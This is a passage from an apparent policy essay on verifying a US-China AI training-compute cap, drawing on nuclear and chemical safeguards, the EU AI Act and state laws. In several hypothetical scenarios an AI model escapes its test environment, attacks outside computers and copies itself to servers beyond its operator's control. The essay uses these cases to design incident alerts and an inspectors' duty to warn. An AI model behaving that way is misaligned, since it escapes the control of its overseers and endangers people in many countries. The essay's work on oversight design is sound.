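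The Annex also limits what inspectors write down. A host can identify sensitive equipment, documents or areas unrelated to the inspection, but it must still demonstrate compliance. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Convention. On a plain reading, an inspector who saw a badly maintained storage tank would leave it out of the report unless it was relevant to chemical weapons. If necessary, the OPCW rewrites the findings in a less sensitive form before sharing them outside the organisation and the inspected state. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only the chemicals on an agreed list, a simple version of the technical filtering proposed for AI.

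Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW routinely gives governments the data they need to judge whether other members are complying, including one another's declarations. Governments must protect this information at the secrecy level the OPCW assigns it and explain how if asked. The Annex provides for investigations of suspected breaches and a commission to settle disputes, and the head of the OPCW can waive the immunity of a staff member who leaks information.

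These rules deal well with an inspector who discloses confidential information. They seem less effective against a government that uses a rival's declaration for economic intelligence, since it received the document legitimately and need not disclose anything. To detect this, the commission would have to find out what the government's officials had used the declaration for. An AI agreement that routinely sent each state the other's declared compute totals would have the same weakness.

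### Test monitoring and tsunami warnings

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a counterexample, because its members have openly agreed to use verification data for purposes other than verification. The treaty has not come into force, but a commission in Vienna already runs a network of more than 300 monitoring stations. They record ground vibrations, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. Member states can receive all the data and the commission's analysis.

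Stations built to catch treaty violations by detecting underground explosions can also detect earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the commission began sending data to tsunami warning centres on a trial basis. Its members approved a permanent arrangement in 2006, and the commission has since signed agreements with the countries that run the centres. In March 2011 it also shared measurements of radioactivity from the Fukushima reactor accident with the IAEA and the World Health Organization.

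The treaty protects confidential information about civil and military sites, but it left room for the tsunami arrangement by stating that none of its provisions restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes. The members approved the arrangement collectively, knowing in advance who would receive the data and for what purpose. An inspector who quietly passed a file to another department would not have that approval.

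The second use was also easy to accept because the data contain few secrets. Indonesia's rivals can learn almost nothing about its armed forces from a recording of an earthquake off Sumatra, while a faster warning could save thousands of lives. The treaty restricts on-site inspections much more tightly, since they would let foreigners search an area for signs of a test. The inspected state may protect sensitive places unrelated to the treaty, and inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work.

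For AI, the equivalent of earthquake data might be the total amount of computing in a country, or power use averaged over a region. Two governments could plausibly agree to share such figures with energy planners. They seem less likely to agree to share training records with a safety institute, even if doing so would benefit the public more.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Compute accounting is similar to the IAEA's bookkeeping. In both, the verifier compares what should be there with what the operator can explain, and reports the difference with a margin of error. An AI agreement could also adopt the nuclear rules almost word for word, listing the permitted uses of training records and limiting access to staff who check the cap.

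But the IAEA's rule separates two subjects, nuclear material and plant safety, that are already fairly distinct. Inspectors can weigh all the uranium in a plant without learning whether its emergency cooling works, and safety inspectors don't need to know whether any fuel is missing to test the cooling. Design information is the main exception, since a drawing of the plant could be useful to both. A limit on training compute is different, because the number of operations used to train a model is itself a rough guide to its capability.

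Nuclear inspectors measure the danger that the agreement was written to prevent. For example, they check how far a country has enriched its uranium, which shows how close the material is to being usable in a bomb. A reactor accident is a separate danger with separate evidence. With a compute cap, the danger behind the rule is largely the one a safety assessor would investigate. Forbidding the verifier to make safety assessments would limit how it used a compute total, but the total would still give it information about that danger.

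Telemetry is a closer precedent for compute totals than nuclear material is, because telemetry and compute totals both help verify a limit but also reveal performance. A full training record is more like the inside of a chemical plant, where the inspector needs to see a small part of a process and the owner wants to hide the rest. Nuclear bookkeeping remains a good precedent for a chip registry, because counting chips doesn't reveal how a particular AI model behaves, just as weighing fuel doesn't reveal how a cooling system works.

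The nuclear rules also assume that the data goes to an international agency that keeps it secret from its own member states. If Washington and Beijing verified a cap directly because they did not trust any agency to do it, each would hold the other's data, and a rule on permitted purposes would depend on their intelligence services obeying it. They would have more reason to limit the number of records they exchange, as New START did.

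### Daley's three warnings

Daley draws three warnings from this history. First, the declarations and monitoring he has in mind are more modest than a cap, since they are meant only to keep each side from being surprised. Second, the precedents can help in choosing methods but not in predicting whether states will agree. Third, some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could win, whereas a country that expects a lasting lead in AI may see no reason to give warning of its progress.

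Daley first warns that evidence of compliance often comes from places that also hold secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military uses. As Daley recounts, missile silos are easy to identify and stand apart from ordinary industry, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI cluster falls somewhere between the two. It is a conspicuous building with a large power supply, but the same chips may train a commercial model one month and be used by an intelligence agency the next.

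Daley therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that the compliance claim can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 falls short of this standard because it is only a promise. Examining designs on the state's own premises comes closer, because the state can see which documents the inspectors consult and the documents do not leave. Daley accepts that nobody has shown that filterability can be achieved for AI computing against a hostile state.

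The second warning is that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst could then combine these clues with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state must also consider what a rival might infer from old data with future AI systems. A treaty cannot prevent a government from drawing conclusions, so the age of the data and how long anyone keeps them matter as much as their stated purpose. INFCIRC/153's provisions on records require operators to keep them for at least five years but set no date for destroying them.

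Daley's third warning is about how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and no seismologist had calculated either. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

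Opponents of a test ban could also exaggerate doubts about detecting tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden AI training run must be before it matters, or when more efficient training has made a compute threshold obsolete. He thinks it is reasonable to monitor training compute for now but not permanently, partly because extra inference compute can give models new abilities.

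He mainly argues that the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. This seems to describe the failed test-ban talks accurately, but the cycle is not inevitable. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory and the narrower inspections that accompanied it gave the United States enough evidence, while exposing much less than the inspections the United States had first proposed. Both governments signed the treaty, although American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

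Daley proposes testing the equipment jointly before negotiating positions harden. Experts would measure what each system detects and what it reveals, including when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. For the nuclear test ban, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is developing too fast for such a long process, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as unofficial or purely national exercises.

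## What do present laws and US-China talks do with compute data?

Governments already collect some of the figures a treaty verifier would want, but mostly to decide which developers must do safety work. The EU has gone furthest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two thresholds under the AI Act. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

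A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The lower threshold also has exceptions. A model that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³. Under a flat cap like MIRI's 10²⁴, the compute total alone would determine whether a model complied, regardless of what it can do.

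### What European developers report

Developers can estimate total compute from their chips or from the model. The Commission's 30 per cent error tolerance matters most near the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the 10²⁵ threshold, so an error well within the tolerance, or a modest amount of reinforcement learning, could put the model over it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The notification includes the developer's compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can begin before training does. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's explanation that companies must allocate computing for a large run well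 in advance and so can predict its size. The Commission may therefore learn of new models as early as the officials who would handle applications under the MIRI draft.

The notification goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office and national authorities can also ask for a developer's technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the Act, this covers the computation used, the training time, the energy consumed and the training data. For a model with systemic risk, it must also describe the developer's evaluations and their results. The documentation for such a model therefore contains both the compute total that a treaty verifier would need and the safety findings that the treaty's parties might want to withhold from the verifier.

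Part of this information becomes public, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A rival can infer from the list that a model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but not whether it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

### What the Commission can check

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the safety rules or giving false or misleading information.

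Under the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. In either case it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A company that opens its model to settle a question about its paperwork therefore has no guarantee that inspectors will ignore a dangerous ability they come across. Finding such abilities is the purpose of the EU law, but an operator under a treaty would see their discovery as the main thing to prevent.

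These powers give the Commission only a limited ability to check compute. An inspector with access to the model could count its parameters, N. The number of training tokens, D, can't be counted from the finished model, so the inspector would depend on the developer's records for D when using the 6ND formula. The Commission has no meters in data centres and no register of chips to compare those records with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers could also get around a threshold through distillation, or by dividing a run so that no single report covers all of it.

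The AI Act also leaves out the models that a rival would worry about most. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A treaty cap that copied these exceptions would have the same gap as one modelled on the military exemption in nuclear safeguards.

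### From federal reports to state laws

The United States briefly had a reporting system that seemed closer to what a treaty would need. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. They had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and submit their red-teaming results. As in the EU, the amount of compute determined who had to report, and much of what they reported was safety information.

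According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. That capacity is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Companies had to report the location and computing power of such clusters, so the order created a small part of a chip registry, limited to the largest sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the capacity threshold could have reached MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

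President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order proved that compute reporting was administratively workable, but that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate when a company had reason to mislead. The order was in force for only 15 months, so it is weak evidence even that reporting is workable.

State laws have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency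 Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

SB 53 does not require any of these documents to include the compute total. Each developer calculates for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and the state sees only the documents that result. SB 53 would therefore be a poor source for a verifier even if California shared everything it received.

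New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit of safety practices could easily leave out how a developer counted its compute. If auditors did examine the count, theirs could be the first routine outside check on such a figure in the United States.

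The penalties suit companies that mostly intend to comply. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, or $140 million if each hour costs $2. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of that. A large company has other reasons to obey, such as its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, but a state fine would not deter a government hiding a military project.

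US federal policy has moved away from compute altogether. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test is classified because publishing the threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. Participation is voluntary, as it is in Britain, where the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

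Under the June order, the American government gets safety assessments that don't depend on compute data. The order also makes those assessments harder to share, because the government keeps its test secret from the American public and so is unlikely to discuss the results with China.

### Sending the figures abroad

The EU has the clearest rules on passing such data to other governments. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

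That is stricter in one way than the nuclear rules in INFCIRC/153, which set no date for destroying records. But Article 78 permits much more than verification. It expressly includes risk assessment, so an official who used a compute figure to decide which model to test for dangerous abilities would be acting as the law intends.

Deletion would also cause trouble for a treaty, because a verifier may need to re-examine records that the regulator has finished with. If a treaty relied on the Commission's files, its drafters would have to make later verification one of the purposes for keeping them.

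Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection. The provision mentions "regulatory authorities of third countries" but not international organisations. On a plain reading, the Commission could send a compute figure to a Chinese or American regulator under a suitable arrangement, but would need another legal basis to send it to a new international verifier.

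The article also offers a model for handling sensitive files. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only supervisors with security clearance may see it. This resembles the IAEA's practice of examining sensitive designs at the plant, although the AI Act lets supervisors obtain a copy. To provide the stronger protection, a treaty would have to leave out the right to a copy.

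California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets state officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Foreign governments and international bodies are not on the list of recipients, but the law does not specify what federal officials may do with the reports they receive. A ratified treaty, or a federal law implementing one, would override the state's rules.

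The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese companies that sell large models in Europe must notify the AI Office. The office could therefore hold compute estimates from both countries that neither government would give the other directly. These estimates would be unverified and would cover only models meant for the European market, but they would be a useful starting point for comparing how American and Chinese developers count compute.

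### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because it was staffed by diplomats and security officials who lacked both technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

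The present talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place during a round of trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

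Neither government has explained publicly how the channel will work. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. She reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

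On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both subjects concern safety, and Bessent mentioned no exchange of chip counts, compute totals or training records.

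Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but he announced no way to check it. Compute records would be little help, since a chip's power draw looks the same whether or not an officer approves the target.

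Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Public accounts of the September and November meetings give no sign that the governments discussed sharing compute data. They may have done so in private, but the political conditions are poor. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An international verifier with a registry of American chips would be close to the global governance he was ruling out.

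The Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and small confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. The work would probably start with cybersecurity and biological weapons. The Asia Society's main reason is that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. This obstacle is more serious for safety talks than for compute verification, because an agency can count chips even if it can't judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen.

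### Alerts without verification

Through the incident channel, a government would volunteer information about a safety failure. Nobody would check that information, and it would include no evidence about computing. A compute agreement such as a training cap would instead give a verifier checked evidence about computing and, ideally, nothing about safety.

Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test environment and breaks into outside computers, and Washington alerts Beijing. Chinese officials learn that the model can carry out such an attack and that its safeguards failed. They can't tell from the alert how much compute the company used or whether the run broke a cap. If no alert comes, they learn even less, because there may have been no incident, the company may have missed one, or Washington may have decided to keep quiet.

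Governments can still accept such a channel more easily than inspections because the sender controls every message. The sending government can wait until a failure threatens both countries, then reveal only what the other side needs to protect itself. Because the sender chooses what to disclose, its alerts are weak evidence of good behaviour.

If the two countries later agreed on a compute cap, they would have to decide whether an alert could start a compliance investigation. An alert about an undeclared model would be an obvious clue to a hidden training run, and a verifier would want to investigate it. But a government that expected every alert to bring inspectors would send fewer of them. To avoid discouraging alerts, the parties could bar the verifier from using them as grounds for an inspection, but they would then be ignoring some of the best evidence of cheating they were likely to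 get.

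## Can a treaty judge compliance without judging safety?

Barring a verifier from acting on incident alerts would keep safety information out of compliance work at one point, but safety judgements can enter a treaty in other ways. Someone has to write the rule and someone has to check it, and the people who check it will notice things and may talk about them. It helps to ask four separate questions about any rule:

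1. Can the parties state it so that nobody has to judge a model's safety in order to apply it?
2. Can the verifier check it with data that says little about safety?
3. Can anything stop the verifier from drawing safety conclusions from that data?
4. Can anything stop the verifier from passing those conclusions on?

### Applying the questions to the sample rules

A chip cap does well on all four. The rule is a limit on the number of H100-equivalents. In an appendix on narrower rules, Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs only the owners' declarations and some assurance that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. The verifier doesn't have to check how owners use their chips, so it needs no access to any model.

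A training cap is just as easy to state but takes more checking. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to know that chips outside the declared runs weren't used to develop models, not what they were used for instead. Workload classification could establish this, and so could locking some chips into groups that are impractical for training. If a data centre uses 70 per cent of its chip-hours to serve customers, the verifier might never need to read their requests.

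For the declared runs, whether a treaty can judge compliance without judging safety depends on what information leaves the system that replays them. A "pass" or "fail" reveals little about safety. But no rule can make staff forget the compute total once they have seen it, and that total is a rough guide to the model's capability.

If a treaty requires models to pass a test, compliance is hard to separate from safety, because the pass mark is a judgement about safety. Negotiators could make that judgement in advance, for example by allowing a model to correctly answer at most 20 per cent of the questions in a particular weapons test. The verifier would then only compare the model's score with that limit, but the score would still be a safety assessment.

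Alternatively, the treaty could require operators only to run the test and keep the result. For rules that only require some work to be done, Baker and colleagues think it is enough to verify that the operator did the work it declared. The verifier would never learn the score, but the rule would not stop an operator from deploying a model that had failed the test.

| Question | Chip cap | Training cap | Testing rule |
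|---|---|---|---|
| Which checks does it need? | Ownership declarations and a search for hidden chips | The same, plus the true size of declared runs and a check that other known chips are not training | The test result, proof that the tested model is the deployed one, and a search for undeclared deployment |
| Can the parties state it without a safety judgement? | Yes | Yes, unless it has safety exemptions | No, though they can fix the pass mark in advance |
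| Can data that says little about safety settle it? | Yes | Yes, if the training record stays sealed | No |
| Can the verifier be kept from safety conclusions? | Mostly | Only if it receives "pass" or "fail" instead of the total | No |
| Can it be kept from passing them on? | It has few to pass on | Yes with a sealed system or a neutral body, but doubtful if rivals exchange data | Partly, because a sealed test can hide the score but not a failure |

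Some researchers would rather limit capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is about controlling when developers produce AIs above a specified capability level. Such a limit addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but it would do about as badly as a testing rule on these four questions. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. A verifier could therefore check a capability limit only after the forbidden model existed.

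### The case for separation

Rival governments can agree on a compute limit even if they want it for different reasons. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, but they note that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. A government that doubts the extinction argument could sign for one of the other reasons. If the verifier had to decide whether each model was dangerous, the governments would have to settle their disagreement first, and would probably reopen it with every new model.

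Counting operations is also further advanced than safety testing. MIRI observes that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree in good faith about how dangerous it is. If two governments disagree over whether a run used 9 × 10²³ or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, there is a right answer, and they might be able to find it by replaying the run.

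Judging only compliance also makes secrets easier to protect, because a verifier with no safety mandate has no grounds to request an operator's test results, reward models or list of dangerous training material.

Such a verifier might also be easier to staff. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body that mostly counts chips and reads meters could recruit many of its staff outside the AI industry, although it would still need some highly paid engineers for replay.

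Finally, judging compliance separately from safety leaves safety regulation to each state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2025 that the EU, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers against safety standards. If a treaty only capped compute, each could keep its own standards and change them without asking the others.

This is also the weakest part of the case, because a model trained under the cap can still be dangerous to people in other countries. China would have to rely on American regulators to catch a dangerous American model. The parties would have to either accept that risk or deal with it in another agreement. Belfield (2025) suggests such an arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. States would regulate safety themselves, with measures such as risk assessments and approval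 before training, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their systems. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would control the spread of advanced chips. Enforcing the chip agreement would not require looking into safety, as the agency's work would.

### A threshold already reflects a view of risk

A compute cap depends on a safety judgement, but negotiators can make that judgement once, for everyone, and leave the verifier to apply the number. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because they expect models trained below it with current methods not to be dangerous. A speed limit also reflects a judgement about danger, but a police officer with a radar gun doesn't have to decide whether a particular driver was being reckless.

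The comparison fails if the treaty treats every breach as a threat to safety. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft lets states respond to credible evidence of such development with "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A verifier who found that a run used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then also be finding that the operator was trying to build something that could destroy humanity. Operators would dispute every FLOP count, and a verifier might hesitate to report a small breach. A treaty meant to separate compliance from safety would do better to base the penalty on the size of the breach.

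### Revising the threshold

More efficient training gradually makes any fixed cap too loose. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks to a third of its size each year. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. Uppsala University contrasts AI, whose capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, with chemical weapons, for which the inspection protocols of 1997 still largely work.

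To revise the cap sensibly, someone has to find out what models of a given size can now do, and that is close to a safety assessment. The parties could avoid it by agreeing on a schedule in advance, such as dividing the cap by three every year:

cap after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years the cap would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to sixtyfold, so the schedule could be badly wrong:

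| Actual yearly improvement | Run with today's methods that would match the largest permitted run after three years |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3 times | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60 times | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The cap would be 27 times as strict as the parties intended if training methods stopped improving, and eight times too loose if the methods improved sixfold a year. A falling cap also makes cheating easier to hide. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and at 40 per cent utilisation these could finish a run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in a little over two months.

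Scher and colleagues would slow improvements in training efficiency by restricting research into them. Someone would then have to decide which research "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The two governments could verify the ban by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in selected organisations. Predicting where a research idea will lead is probably harder than testing a finished model, so protecting the threshold this way requires the verifier to make more safety judgements than it avoids.

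A second body could instead gather the evidence on capability and recommend a new cap. It would still judge safety, but without access to the verifier's files on individual operators.

### Exemptions for approved runs

A cap with no exceptions would stop some useful projects, such as a very large model for reading medical scans. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of its technical body deems safe. Some exempt runs could exceed the cap. Whoever grants an exemption must judge whether the project is safe, and would probably want to see test results.

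The parties could define exemptions by features that a verifier can check, such as whether the training data contains only medical scans. That keeps safety judgements out of individual cases, but a simple definition will sometimes be wrong. An exemption for all biological data would cover a model trained on viral genomes, even though that model might be more dangerous than a chatbot.

It may be better to send applications to the body that revises the threshold. If that body approved a run, it would send the verifier a commitment to the approved code and data. The verifier would check whether the actual run matched the commitment and would not need to know why the run was approved.

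### Whether totals are enough

The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that narrow data, such as a model's total training compute or the division of computing between training and inference, is not enough to guard against covert development or deployment. It says the hardest violation to detect is an operator secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. For example, requests made to commit fraud take the same computing as legitimate ones, so no compute total would reveal them.

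This is a good argument against relying on totals to enforce a ban on fraud. It applies less to a compute cap, which limits a total, though a verifier still needs detailed records to tell one long run from two short ones.

A sealed system can keep those records private, but the parties could still decide later to use them to answer new questions, which is the greater threat to keeping compliance separate from safety judgments. The draft favors this flexibility but also asks readers whether capturing every forward pass is "trying too much". It probably is for a treaty with a single compute cap. The verifier could keep detailed evidence for training runs and use cheaper checks to confirm that other chips weren't training.

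### When an inspector sees signs of danger

Suppose a replayed segment of a training run doesn't match the operator's record, and the operator lets an inspector read that day's logs to find out why. The cause is a software update, and the run is well under the cap. But the logs also show that the model got out of its test environment and began copying itself to a server the operator doesn't control. Nobody has broken the treaty. A sealed system makes such a discovery less likely, but people will still visit sites and investigate unclear results.

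The treaty could forbid inspectors from telling anyone but the operator about a danger they find. Operators could then cooperate with compliance checks without worrying about what else an inspector might notice. Even a strict secrecy rule should require inspectors to tell the operator, since this would reveal nothing to a rival. But if the operator already knew and did nothing, the inspector would have to keep quiet about a danger to people in many countries, including the inspector's own. Some inspectors would leak, and one frightened inspector might reveal far more than an official warning would. If the model then caused serious harm and the public learned that inspectors had known of the danger, the agreement might not survive.

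At the other extreme, the verifier could share everything relevant to safety with both governments. This would give the governments the best chance of responding to a common danger, but it would also give operators a strong incentive to know less about their own models. If a laboratory tested whether its model could help make a pathogen, the results might reach a rival, and the laboratory could avoid that risk by skipping the test. Each government would also have a reason to prolong inspections, since each extra day could produce more intelligence.

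Full sharing would be especially hard to accept under a treaty that allowed military enforcement. An operator might fear that its honest safety report would help a rival build a case for attacking its data centre.

A narrow duty to warn falls between these extremes and would apply only to a few defined events. The definition matters because real emergencies will be rare. Suppose inspectors read 500 sets of logs a year and one contains a real emergency. If inspectors may report anything that worries them, they might recognise the emergency 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm over 2 per cent of the other logs. That would produce about ten false warnings a year, and fewer than 1 warning in 13 would be real.

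Inspectors using a short list of observable events might recognise only half of the real emergencies but raise a false alarm over 0.1 per cent of the other logs. On average, they would give one real warning and one false one every two years. The list would miss more emergencies, but a government that received a warning would have good reason to take it seriously.

The list should probably cover dangers that the operator no longer controls and leave out dangerous abilities. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but remains in a locked data centre is a matter for the host country's regulator, whereas one that is copying itself to outside computers may threaten other countries within hours. If the list leaves out abilities, an operator's own test results would never trigger a warning, so it would have less reason to avoid testing. The operator might still be tempted to stop logging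 its models' outside connections, but a verifier could require those logs for its compliance checks.

Scher and colleagues come closest to a duty to warn in their protections for whistleblowers who report breaches of the agreement or "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". The clause gives people a right to report but doesn't oblige them to. It covers public officials and anyone else with relevant information, and it overrides non-disclosure agreements, so on a plain reading it would also protect a treaty inspector.

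The clause is narrow because extinction is a very high bar, but it is also vague because experts disagree enormously about which activities carry that risk. One inspector might report every large training run while another reports nothing. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator and the verifier agree in advance on what whistleblowers may disclose, and that this exclude digital transfers of models, data or code outside a system that protects confidentiality. An inspectors' duty to warn could have the same limits.

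### One possible design

Imagine a treaty between the United States and China with a single cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. A verification body asks the same questions every quarter:

- Does the chip registry account for every chip the factories made?
- Is the unexplained computing at each known site below 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the cap?
- Did every declared run stay under the cap that applied when it began?

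The body can answer only "yes", "no" or "unresolved". It can't add a question unless both governments amend the treaty. Any unexplained computing carries over to the next quarter.

A separate threshold panel has its own staff and no access to the verification files. It tests published models and uses whatever evidence national safety institutes volunteer. Each year it recommends a cap, which takes effect if both governments agree. If they don't agree, the cap falls by half. The new cap applies only to new runs, so nobody has to retest old ones and reveal more about their size. The panel also handles applications for exemptions. When it approves a run, it sends the verification body only a commitment to that run.

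Operators keep their training records for two years. The verification body keeps its answers and the commitments, but destroys its notes, photographs and meter readings 90 days after it settles a question. The other government receives the answer and, if there was a breach, its rough size. Neither body may give operators' information to an intelligence agency or a safety regulator. The host country's own regulators can still demand records from the operator under national law.

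The emergency exception covers two events: a model running outside its operator's control, and a cyberattack in progress from an inspected site. In the case of the model that copied itself, it would work like this:

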